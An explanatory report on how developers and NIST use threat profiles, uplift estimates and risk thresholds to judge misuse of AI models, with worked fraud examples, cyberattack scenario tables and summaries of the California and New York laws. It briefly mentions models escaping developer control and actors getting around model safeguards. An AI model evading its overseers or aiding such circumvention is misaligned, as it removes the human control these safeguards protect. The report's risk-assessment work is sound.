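# Using threat profiles to set risk thresholds for AI misuse

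## What misuse risk is and how threat profiles came to be used for thresholds

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. A swindler who has a chatbot write scam letters is misusing it, whereas a nurse who trusts a wrong dosage from it has had an accident, which calls for different remedies. Several developers of powerful models start from threat profiles when they try to judge misuse risk before release. A threat profile describes one way people could misuse a model: who would do it, what steps lead to the harm, what the model contributes to each step, and what the harm is. A developer can estimate the risk in each profile, compare the estimate with a limit, and then release the model, hold it back or add protections.

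The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that publishes technical standards, tried to turn this procedure into general guidance. Under the first draft of its guideline, NIST AI 800-1, issued in July 2024, developers set a limit on risk for every threat profile. The institute removed this step from the second draft, issued in January 2025.

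### The basic terms

The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) takes its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by predicting parts of the data from other parts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) and is useful in many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. A general assistant that can find security holes in software would fit, because that skill is useful both to the engineers who maintain the software and to people who want to break into it. A model still counts even if its safeguards make it refuse every dangerous request. Small specialised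 models fall outside the definition, although NIST concedes that some of them, such as certain image generators, can also be misused to cause harm.

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) defines risk as a composite of the probability that a harm occurs and the magnitude of that harm. The probability, or likelihood, depends on how often people attempt the misuse and how often an attempt succeeds. The magnitude, or severity, is how much harm a successful attempt does. Likelihood multiplied by severity gives expected harm, usually stated per year.

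Suppose, using invented figures for invoice fraud, that without the new model criminals send false invoices to 10,000 firms a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $40,000. That makes 100 successful frauds and an expected harm of $4 million a year. This is the baseline, the risk that would exist without the model. Now suppose the model makes the invoices easier to write and more convincing, so that attempts rise to 15,000 and the success rate doubles to two in a hundred. Expected harm rises to $12 million a year. The marginal risk is the increase due to the model, which is 200 frauds and $8 million a year. The doubled success rate is an example of uplift, which is how much the model improves a criminal's ability to commit the fraud compared with other available tools.

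A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. The developer in this example might decide in advance not to release a model that adds more than 100 frauds a year of about $40,000 each. On the figures above, it would then have to hold the model back or protect it better. Stating likelihood and severity separately is useful because an organisation that would accept those frauds might well refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a $4 billion loss, even though the expected harm is the same.

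A capability threshold is a level of model capability beyond which the developer must add safeguards. For invoice fraud, the threshold might be that if the model can carry on an entire deceptive correspondence with an accounts department in a controlled test, without human help, the developer must monitor for fraud before release. The developer can apply this threshold without estimating how many criminals there are. However, the link from the capability to the harm remains implicit in whatever reasoning led the developer to set the threshold there.

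Both kinds of limit reflect a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation or society is willing to accept. A company might tolerate some extra fraud from a writing assistant that millions of people use for honest letters, but almost no added chance of an attack that kills thousands. A threshold defines this tolerance precisely enough for someone to check it.

Threat profiles are needed because testing a model measures only part of the danger. NIST stresses in both drafts that misuse risk also depends on the motives, resources and constraints of malicious actors and on society's defences. Many serious harms require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or complicated work in the physical world. Malicious actors may already have tools that suit them better than a language model, and controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the developer does. A high score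 on a test of specialist knowledge is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone has specified who would use that knowledge and for which step in causing harm.

### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

Companies began writing policies of this kind before NIST did. NIST recommends that developers document their key threat profiles, and alongside this recommendation it cites four company policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and 2024 policies from Google DeepMind and the coding company Magic.

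In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Companies could define the thresholds in terms of capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. The commitments gave little guidance on how to choose a threshold, but the institute's first draft, two months later, set out a method.

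### The first draft: a threshold for every profile

The July 2024 draft is voluntary guidance with seven objectives, each with a set of suggested practices. Three of the practices cover the steps from listing possible misuses to setting a risk threshold.

NIST's Practice 1.1 is to draw up and maintain a list of threat profiles covering the significant ways malicious actors might misuse the model. For each profile, the developer names the capabilities of concern, the actors who might use them, and the malicious tasks those actors might accomplish. NIST advises starting from known dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. It also suggests bringing in outside experts to find gaps in the list, perhaps by letting them experiment freely with the model. The developer then records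 how it chose the profiles and why it thinks the list covers enough.

In Practice 1.2, the developer assesses the impact of each profile, assuming the actor "successfully misused the model". The developer estimates how much the model would increase the scale of the malicious activity, cut its cost or make it more effective, compared with the actor's other resources, including other models. The developer then estimates the "scale, frequency, or probability" of attempts. Finally, it considers defences outside the model that would stop the harm no matter how cheap or easy the model made the attack.

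The practice is framed around severity, the harm if the misuse succeeds, but it also covers half of likelihood, which is how often people will try. The other half, the chance that an attempt succeeds, has no separate entry and is covered only indirectly, through the advice on effectiveness and on outside defences. In the fraud case, a developer who followed the text exactly would write down the 15,000 attempts and the $40,000 but could leave out the two-in-a-hundred chance of success, which is needed to calculate the expected harm.

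Practice 2.1 is headed "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable". Its first recommendation is to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, based on the impact assessment and other relevant information. The developer should consider how much the model lowers the cost of the malicious task, how many more people could now accomplish it, and how much better or on what larger scale a given actor could do it. The developer should also weigh the model's benefits against the risks, consider legal obligations, and keep refining the thresholds as circumstances change. NIST gives "increases in expected benefits" as an example of such a change, so a threshold can loosen as the model becomes more valuable. The draft contains no figures and leaves the developer to decide what level of risk is unacceptable for each profile.

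The developer then applies the thresholds twice. Before developing a more capable model, it considers the capabilities it expects together with the probability that someone steals the model, and adjusts or halts development until the risk of theft is within the thresholds (Practice 3.2). Before release, it checks the assessed risk, taking safeguards into account, against the thresholds again and decides whether to go ahead with the deployment or to modify, delay or cancel it (Practice 5.3). NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the organisation's risk tolerance, with a wider margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. The draft's glossary defines neither "risk threshold" nor "risk tolerance", and the text uses them more or less interchangeably; in Practice 3.2, for example, the heading uses one term and the recommendation beneath it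 uses the other.

### The second draft: safeguards matched to capabilities

The institute received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, and released the second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists the key updates: appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse (with its own categories of actor) and cyberattacks, more weight on marginal risk, provisions for open models, and advice for other businesses in the supply chain. The second draft also no longer has a threshold for each profile, but this change is not on the list and the announcement doesn't explain it.

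The assessment half of the procedure improved. The developer now starts by forecasting the new model's capabilities from "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar abilities, and writes threat profiles from that forecast before training starts. The profiles are also fuller than in the first draft, which covered capabilities, actors and tasks. NIST now asks for the whole chain of tasks leading to the harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. A reader can then see which steps the model would help with.

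Under Practice 1.3, the developer then estimates, for each profile, "the likelihood of harm occurring and the impact if that harm occurred". This fills the gap in the earlier version, because the likelihood of harm depends on the chance of success as well as the frequency of attempts. NIST recommends both quantitative and qualitative assessments where possible, and measures the model's contribution against the tools that actors already have. Developers should consider how many malicious actors there may be, along with their aims and abilities, and should state where the estimate is uncertain. The new version also adds documentation comparing past predictions with the real-world effects of proxy models. For example, a developer who had predicted 200 extra frauds from last year's model would have to look up how many occurred, where the data exist.

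The two drafts diverge at Objective 2. In the first draft, the objective was to "determine acceptable levels of misuse risk". In the second, it is to find a strategy for applying suitable mitigations to each capability that may create misuse risk. Under the new Practice 2.1, developers map the capabilities they expect to the safeguards those capabilities need. They weigh the costs and benefits of the safeguards, gather evidence that the safeguards are adequate, and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". Apart from that phrase, little remains of the first draft's threshold, and none of the practices under the seven objectives involves stating how much risk, in any given profile, would be too much.

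In the fraud example, a developer following the first draft would record a limit, such as "no more than 100 added frauds a year", next to an estimate of 200. Anyone who saw the file could tell that the model was over the limit, and could dispute the estimate or the limit separately. A developer following the second draft would record a better estimate that states both likelihood and severity. It would also commit to monitoring for fraud and blocking the accounts responsible, because the model can sustain a deceptive correspondence, and would give evidence that these measures are enough. An outsider could examine that evidence but would have no figure to compare it with, because the developer need not quantify how much risk it tolerates.

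The second draft also reduces the number of decisions. NIST notes in a footnote that one capability can give rise to several threat profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a state might both use automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, in different ways. The first draft would have set a threshold for each profile, and the model might have passed one and failed the other. In the second draft, developers consider both profiles when deciding which safeguards the capability needs. This is simpler to run and suits the evidence developers have, since they can test a capability directly but can only estimate what a foreign intelligence service would do with it. It also makes the guideline close to a set of capability thresholds, though NIST does not use that term or ask for a fixed line that triggers the safeguards.

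The rules for release shifted in the same direction. The margin of safety used to be the gap between the estimated risk and the organisation's tolerance. It is now the gap between the estimated risk and the risk anticipated in the real world, so it allows for error in the estimate instead of measuring the distance from a limit. If a developer cannot manage the risk, the draft advises it to consider modifying or delaying the deployment. It no longer mentions canceling the deployment there, although an appendix still lists stopping development as an example mitigation. The developer is still to document its grounds for thinking that the risks of a deployment were within its "risk tolerances", which it can hardly do honestly without some limit in mind. But the draft no longer asks the developer to write that limit down beforehand, and a limit set after seeing the estimate is much easier to meet.

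Companies that had signed the Seoul commitments still had to set thresholds to keep their promise. The second draft mentions the commitments once, as something developers might consider when writing their public transparency reports.

### The guideline since June 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. The comment period continued until 15 March. Because the guideline had never been binding, the revocation did not relieve developers of any duty, but it did remove one of the instructions under which the institute was writing. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

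NIST does not seem to have finished or withdrawn the guideline, AI 800-1. In early December 2026, the latest item about it on the centre's news page was the January 2025 announcement of the second draft. Both drafts were still on a list of current drafts that NIST updated on 2 March 2026, but this is weak evidence of the guideline's status because the list also includes drafts from 2019.

Work on related subjects has continued, mostly on measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests in the same numbered series, for comment until 31 March 2026. AI 800-3, also in the series, covers the statistics of evaluating language models. The federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means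 for the Pentagon*, and the centre has changed its name again, to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its stated tasks include guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and voluntary agreements.

The centre's newest draft is the closest in subject to AI 800-1. With NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asked on 24 November 2026 for comments on SP 2400-801 by 22 February 2027. Developers need to know uplift, among other quantities, to assess a threat profile, but they decide separately how much uplift to accept. The only federal guideline in this line of work that told developers to set that amount for each profile is the July 2024 draft, which has been superseded.

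## Threat profiles: naming the actor, the steps and the harm

A threat profile has four parts: the actor, the chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm. In a profile of invoice fraud, the actor might be a group of five or six criminals with no contacts inside the firms they target. They have to find out which suppliers a firm pays, write a convincing invoice in a supplier's name, answer any questions from the accounts department, and collect the money through a bank account that nobody can trace to them. A language model would help greatly with the writing and the answers, somewhat with the research, and very little with the bank account. The harm is about $40,000 per victim.

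Listing the tasks in order shows which ones limit the criminals. If they already write convincing invoices but struggle to find usable bank accounts, a better writing tool will barely increase the amount they steal.

Developers call producing threat profiles "threat modelling". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its report *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the practice comes from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts begin with broad catastrophic contexts and narrow them to specific outcomes that a model might help someone cause. Companies and researchers also use the terms "threat scenario" and "risk scenario" for descriptions with much the same parts.

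### Capabilities, hazards and forecasts

A capability is something the model can do, such as keeping up a long, consistent correspondence. Clerks use that capability for honest work every day, but it becomes a hazard, a possible source of harm, once somebody can see how it might hurt people. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) place the hazard at the start of a causal sequence in which an actor uses it to cause a harmful event. (They work at SaferAI, a French non-profit focused on AI risk management.) A threat profile describes that whole sequence, from the actor who uses the hazard to the people harmed.

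A threat profile describes a possible attack without predicting how many times it will be attempted or when, and a developer can write one for an attack that nobody has yet tried. Leaving the estimates until afterwards lets reviewers agree that a pathway exists while they argue about how often anyone will follow it.

Capability thresholds also depend on threat profiles, although the profile may be implicit, because without a threat scenario in mind a developer has no reason to set the threshold at one level rather than another. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), capability thresholds mark abilities that are relevant to a threat scenario, while outcome-based thresholds define the scenario itself.

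NIST's example of automated vulnerability discovery, with one profile for a criminal organisation and another for a state, is a good test of the definition. NIST's appendix on cyberattacks contains most of what a developer needs to fill in both profiles.

Suppose the criminals want ransom. They can use the model to attack thousands of firms and give up on the ones that resist, so they can profit even if the model often fails. They may only need to exploit common flaws in websites. The harm is a large number of moderate losses.

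Suppose a state wants to spy on one foreign ministry. Its operators may need to find a flaw in hardened software, such as an operating system or a firewall. Defenders watch the network closely, so a failed attempt could expose the operators, who therefore need a model that is right nearly every time. The state already employs experts who can do this work, so the model may save them time without giving them a new capability. The harm is the loss of secrets, which is hard to express in dollars.

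The two profiles differ in all four parts, even though they use the same name for the capability. That name is too broad because it covers both common web flaws and flaws in hardened systems, which NIST considers significantly different in difficulty and impact. By testing on ordinary websites, the developer would learn a good deal about the threat from the criminals but almost nothing about the threat from the spies.

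### Grading the actors

A developer cannot write a profile for every criminal or intelligence officer in the world, so it has to group them. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST separates states, which often have teams of scientists, specialised facilities and strategic aims, from everyone else. It then offers three illustrative categories of non-state actor:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and potential access to relevant facilities;
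- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant part of biology;
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

Within each category, NIST suggests looking at scientific and laboratory experience, available time, the ability to obtain materials, and the ability to access a model and use it well. This last ability includes getting around safeguards and stealing the model, so a skilled biologist who is poor with computers may get less out of a model than a mediocre biologist who is good with them.

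NIST sorts the obstacles these actors face into three kinds. Technical barriers are the scientific difficulties, including the need for tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. A model may lower these barriers with detailed guidance. Operational barriers are the need for premises, equipment, money, time and staff, and suppliers' screening of customers. A model cannot provide a laboratory, but it may help an actor plan around a shortage. Motivational barriers include never having thought of using such a weapon, believing it too difficult, and fearing identification. A model might do harm merely by making a complicated project look manageable, or by reducing the need for accomplices who could lose their nerve or talk.

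How much difference a model makes therefore depends on who uses it. A trained biologist already has much of the scientific knowledge but may lack money and help. An untrained person working alone lacks nearly everything, and good scientific advice removes only some of the obstacles. NIST notes that the potential impact may be limited if an actor overcomes technical barriers but not operational ones. A profile in which a chatbot teaches an amateur some biology is incomplete unless it also explains how the amateur obtains the premises and materials.

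This is a lot of work, and NIST does not expect it for every model. It considers detailed profiles necessary mainly when a model may extend the chemical and biological capabilities available to malicious actors. In other cases, a developer can usually use something simpler, such as a comparison with similar models already in use.

For cyberattacks, many analysts use a scale from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They devised it for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from thieves. It has five levels of operational capacity:

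- OC1: amateur attempts, typically by hobbyists;
- OC2: opportunistic efforts by professionals;
- OC3: operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- OC4: standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions;
- OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

An OC5 operation may be comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, uses the same five levels.

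The levels describe operations rather than actors. An intelligence service that can mount an OC5 operation may spend most of its time on much cheaper ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) converts the scale into one for actors by calling someone an OC3 actor if OC3 is the most they would attempt. This is convenient, but it leaves out motive. A criminal syndicate that wants ransom and one that wants trade secrets could both be OC3 while attacking different firms by different means. NIST's cyber appendix uses motive as well as sophistication, and separates extortion from theft of intellectual property and espionage from sabotage. It also covers people who sell break-ins to others and "hacktivists", who attack for a cause.

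### Choosing a few profiles to stand for many

Even after this grouping, there are hundreds of combinations. The three dimensions in SaferAI's method are the actor, the target and the "vector", or type of attack. Five levels of actor, the sixteen sectors on the US government's list of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack make 560 combinations, the number Murray and colleagues give for their cyber example. They do not treat intent or the strength of the target's defences as separate dimensions, because the actor and vector largely imply the intent, and the target implies the defences.

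In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues used four principles to shorten the list. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists bringing down critical infrastructure, as well as near-duplicates and scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. After several rounds with four cybersecurity experts, they had nine scenarios.

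| Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Firms with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages, including business email fraud |
| OC2 | Firms with money or valuable data | Purchased passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Firms with money or valuable data | Phishing and password-stealing software, to sell access to others |
| OC3 | Firms with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
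| OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen data |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to foreign states | Disguised malware and theft of data |

Two scenarios are duplicates only if the difference between them does not matter to the question being studied. In two pairs of rows, the scenarios differ only in the size of the target. Murray and colleagues kept both scenarios in each pair to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

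The scenarios cover some targets better than others. Six of the nine concern firms with money or data, but none covers transport and emergency services, one of the four types the researchers sorted targets into. They also measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, which suits ransomware better than an attack that puts lives at risk.

Because the team kept only scenarios where it expected AI to help, a finding that AI raises the risk in most of them would not show that AI raises the risk of most cyberattacks. Choosing scenarios this way is sensible for a developer looking for possible harms, but it would give a poor estimate of AI's average effect on risk.

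Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) listed catastrophic outcomes to prevent and worked backwards to threat scenarios that might produce them. Each outcome had to meet four criteria. It had to be "plausible", meaning that Meta could identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one scenario along that pathway that it could simulate. It had to be catastrophic in scale. It had to be "net new", meaning that it could not currently be brought about at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools and resources. Its effects also had to be either immediate or beyond any feasible remedy.

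Meta announced a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version keeps all four criteria but rewords "net new". An outcome now qualifies if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and resources "but without access to general-purpose AI". This keeps enormous scams on Meta's list even after a rival's chatbot has made them cheap to run. Read literally, the old wording counted existing AI models among the existing tools, so such scams would no longer have counted as new, and Meta could have removed them from its list just as they became a real problem.

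Meta also changed what its scenarios cover. Each one used to describe an essential part of the path to the catastrophe. Meta reasoned that if a model could not get an attacker through that part, the attacker could not cause the catastrophe. This approach requires less testing, but it works only if attackers cannot bypass the chosen part. Meta now tries to simulate the whole path. It also asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, whereas in most cases it used to ask whether the model would "uniquely enable" it. In one cyber scenario, Meta changed the target from a corporate network with the best available security to one with typical security. Many more organisations fit that description, and a less capable model could break into them.

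The "plausible" criterion is somewhat questionable in both versions. Meta reasonably wants scenarios it can simulate so that it can base its decisions on evidence. But its ability to simulate an attack depends partly on the state of its own testing, so a severe harm could fail the criterion just because Meta can't yet test for it. The second version partly addresses this problem by setting aside a group of potentially catastrophic outcomes for further research.

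### Missing, overlapping and overbroad profiles

A missing profile is the hardest fault to detect, because developers design their later tests around the profiles they have. An attack that nobody thought of goes untested and adds nothing to the estimate of total risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they keep to categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers scored only written commitments, so some companies may search more widely than they promise to. Meta, for one, runs workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and concedes that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

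NIST suggests several ways to look for gaps in a set of threat profiles. One is to check the set against history. Several of the costliest cyberattacks on record were worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, so a list of cyber profiles without a worm is probably missing something. NIST also recommends war games with specialists and economic models of crime. The models can reveal targets that are currently not worth a skilled criminal's time. A $400 fraud against a corner shop is not worth an evening of a human swindler's work, but it may well be worth a few cents of computing. Historical records would contain few such frauds, so a developer who chose profiles only by past prevalence would miss them.

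The opposite mistake is to count the same harm twice. Suppose that 60 of the 200 invoice frauds added by the model in the earlier example involve a supplier's hijacked email account, and that the developer has separate profiles for invoice fraud and hijacked accounts. Adding the two gives 260 frauds and $10.4 million a year, when the true figures are 200 and $8 million. SaferAI's list may contain a similar overlap. In one scenario, a group steals passwords to sell. In another, a group buys passwords and uses them to steal data. Both may include the same loss to the same firm. Estimating the two scenarios separately is fine, but anyone who adds the estimates must first decide which one should include the loss.

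Double counting can also make a risk look too small, if an obstacle is counted twice. In the fraud example, two false invoices in a hundred succeed. Suppose this rate already allows for clerks who telephone the real supplier to check. If the developer then adds the telephone check as a separate step that stops half the attempts, the success rate falls to one in a hundred, and 15,000 attempts yield 150 frauds instead of 300. The baseline of 100 comes from crime records, so it does not change. The model now appears to add 50 frauds instead of 200, and a developer with a limit of 100 would release it. Murray and colleagues guard against this in their cyber models. If the odds of the other steps already account for the chance of detection, they leave out the step of avoiding detection or treat it as certain to succeed.

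A profile can also be too broad to estimate. "Criminals use the model to defraud businesses" covers both the $400 fraud on the corner shop and a $4 million fraud on a bank, so no expert could give a sensible figure for the number of attempts or the typical loss. Splitting the profile makes both figures easier to estimate. It also lets the developer match a step to a particular test of the model and see which step a safeguard should block.

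But splitting also has drawbacks, as Murray and colleagues explain. An expert who is asked whether a foreign intelligence service could get into a network can draw on a general sense of how such operations turn out. If the question covers only six specific techniques, the expert has to ignore any other technique the service might actually use. Experts may also imagine different versions of each small step, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen. SaferAI's working rule is to keep dividing until an expert can estimate each piece, and to stop where choosing the pieces would introduce more error than it removes. For the most capable states, whose methods are often unknown, its researchers usually leave "initial access" as a single step.

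Very narrow profiles also let developers meet a risk threshold without reducing harm if each profile has its own threshold, as in NIST's first draft. A developer facing 200 added frauds and a limit of 100 could split the profile by size of victim into groups of 80, 70 and 50. Every group would pass, but the same number of people would be defrauded. Limits for each profile therefore need either a rule about how finely developers may divide profiles or a second limit on the total.

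### Who writes the profiles and who may read them

These choices require a good deal of judgement. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), a comment on the first draft, called for more specific recommendations to help developers with threat profiles, risk thresholds and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. NIST's second draft, which categorises actors and lists barriers, is much more specific about profiles but less specific about thresholds.

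The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties non-profit, welcomed the second draft but wanted NIST to say more about who the experts should be. NIST already recommended expert advice on threat profiles, but the center worried that developers might get it only from their own employees, who have a strong interest in the outcome. An employee who adds a frightening profile to the list may delay a product that colleagues have worked on for a year, while an independent expert has less to lose by adding one.

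The center also asked NIST to make clear that experts can come from the social sciences. Engineers can measure what a model does, but a profile also depends on how criminals behave and organise themselves and how abusive images usually spread, which people who study offenders are more likely to know. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST expects the developer to assess the model's technical abilities and government agencies to contribute what they know about threat actors and past incidents, some of it secret.

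The center acknowledges that this secrecy is one reason developers rely on insiders. An accurate profile may require information that a developer cannot safely share. The finished profile can also be sensitive, because a careful description of how to cause a catastrophe, with the difficult steps marked, would help someone planning one. For chemical and biological risks, NIST suggests that developers may publish their general method, broad categories of actor, the factors they used to set priorities and how they chose their experts. It advises caution with detailed scenarios, newly discovered pathways and risk estimates for particular scenarios. Meta publishes a short description of each threat scenario but withholds the full steps and the capabilities they require. It says, much as it did in 2025, that it is still working out how to balance transparency and security.

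This caution limits what outside reviewers can check. They can learn that a company considered lone actors with little training, but not which obstacles it assumed those actors would face, so they cannot tell whether it left one out or counted one twice. If the risk estimate is also confidential, they cannot see how close the risk came to the company's limit. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that vague, high-level documentation easily fails to achieve its purpose, and a published list of broad categories could fail in the same way.

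The case for secrecy is weaker in some fields than in others. For cyberattacks, NIST encourages developers to share their full analysis where possible, because defenders and researchers can then correct its assumptions. Murray and colleagues published a complete baseline model of one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and their estimates, so that experts could say exactly where they disagreed. For biological weapons, the harm from a comparable publication might outweigh the benefit of expert criticism. The practical compromise is to show the full profiles to a small group that can check the reasoning, such as government specialists and independent experts bound to confidentiality. Everyone else then has to rely on that group's assessment.

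## Severity: how much harm a successful misuse would do

For invoice fraud, severity is about $40,000 per victim. In many other profiles, severity can't be summed up in one figure, because one successful attack might kill nobody and the next might kill thousands. The developer then has to decide whether to report the average, the yearly total or the worst case.

### Average, yearly and worst-case harm

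Harm given success is the average harm per successful attempt. Expected harm is that average multiplied by the expected number of successes per year. Worst-case harm is the most harm a single success could do. The three measures can rank the same profiles differently, as these invented examples show.

| Profile | Successes | Average deaths per success | Expected deaths per year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
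| Hospital attacks: each delays care and one patient dies | 100 a year | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Pandemic attack: kills a million people | 1-in-10,000 chance a year | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Outbreak attack: kills 10 people, but 5 million in one success out of 1,000 | 1 every ten years | about 5,010 | about 501 | 5,000,000 |

Of the three, the pandemic attack would do the most harm on average if it succeeded. The outbreak attack has the highest expected harm and the most harmful worst case. The hospital attacks rank last on average harm given success and on worst case, and tie with the pandemic attack on expected harm.

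The two threats have the same expected harm, but they differ greatly in how that harm would occur. The hospital attacks would kill roughly 80 to 120 people every year, and officials could see whether their countermeasures were working. The pandemic attack has a 1% chance of happening in a given century. Its expected harm is correctly averaged at 100 deaths a year, but no actual year would have a death toll close to that average.

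Worst-case harm is the easiest of the three to misuse, because it leaves out likelihood and analysts can always imagine something worse. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines three economic models of cyber risk that RAND published in 2018. One model's $10.1 trillion total included assets that no cyberattack could affect, such as a cornfield. Another took about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, assumed that every firm would lose revenue at the same rate, and arrived at $22.5 trillion. That is about 22% of the world's yearly output, which is too high to be the actual cost of cybercrime. The paper treats these totals as theoretical maximums, which is closer to what RAND intended.

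A worst case is more informative when it comes with an account of what would have to happen. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series takes this approach to the American power grid. (GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also published the cybercrime study.) A catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. The profile therefore goes far beyond past experience, although that doesn't make such an attack impossible.

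### Units of harm

Deaths are the simplest unit of harm, but counting them ignores the victims' ages and survivors' injuries. Injuries range from a broken wrist to paralysis, so adding them up requires a scale of severity. Analysts can measure disruption in person-days, and the blackout would come to 700 million. However, person-days don't distinguish between a day without power in most homes, where it is an inconvenience, and one on a hospital ward, where it can be fatal.

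Money is the usual common unit. To convert deaths into dollars, economists often use the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, the hospital attacks cost $1 billion a year.

Converting deaths into money makes threat profiles comparable, but it has two weaknesses. The conversion is based on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and richer people can pay more, so a naive calculation values their lives more highly. Small risks to individuals are also a poor guide to what a million deaths at once would do to a country. It is often better to report deaths and money separately and let the people who set the limit decide how to compare them.

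Some harms are hard to express in either unit. NIST's guideline covers sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, where the injury is mainly to the victim's dignity, privacy and peace of mind. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes harm to human rights, greater inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms among the risks a society might refuse to accept, and recommends adding qualitative assessments to the numbers. This keeps such harms in view but doesn't settle how to weigh the erosion of democratic norms against, say, 50 deaths.

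Severity estimates can miss important harms even in cybercrime, where money seems the natural unit. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out victims' trauma, lost trust in online services, and the suffering of people whom traffickers force to work in scam centres. They think these harms may exceed the costs they did count.

### The severity figures in California and New York law

SB 53, California's September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" partly by severity (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). The risk must be that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

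Those two figures work better as separate triggers than as an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. An exchange rate would value a death at about $20 million, and it would value a serious injury at the same amount, because the law counts the two equally.

The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct by the model. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escape the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A gang that closely directed a model through a billion-dollar ransomware campaign would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, although most people would call that misuse. The definition also excludes the risk from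 information that is already publicly available in much the same form from other sources.

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The definition in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) did not require the harm to come from a single incident.

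New York replaced that definition in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definition, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same figures, list of conduct and single-incident wording as California's. It also specifies that a fall in share value does not count as damage or loss. Without that rule, a breach that cost customers little could pass $1 billion just because investors panicked.

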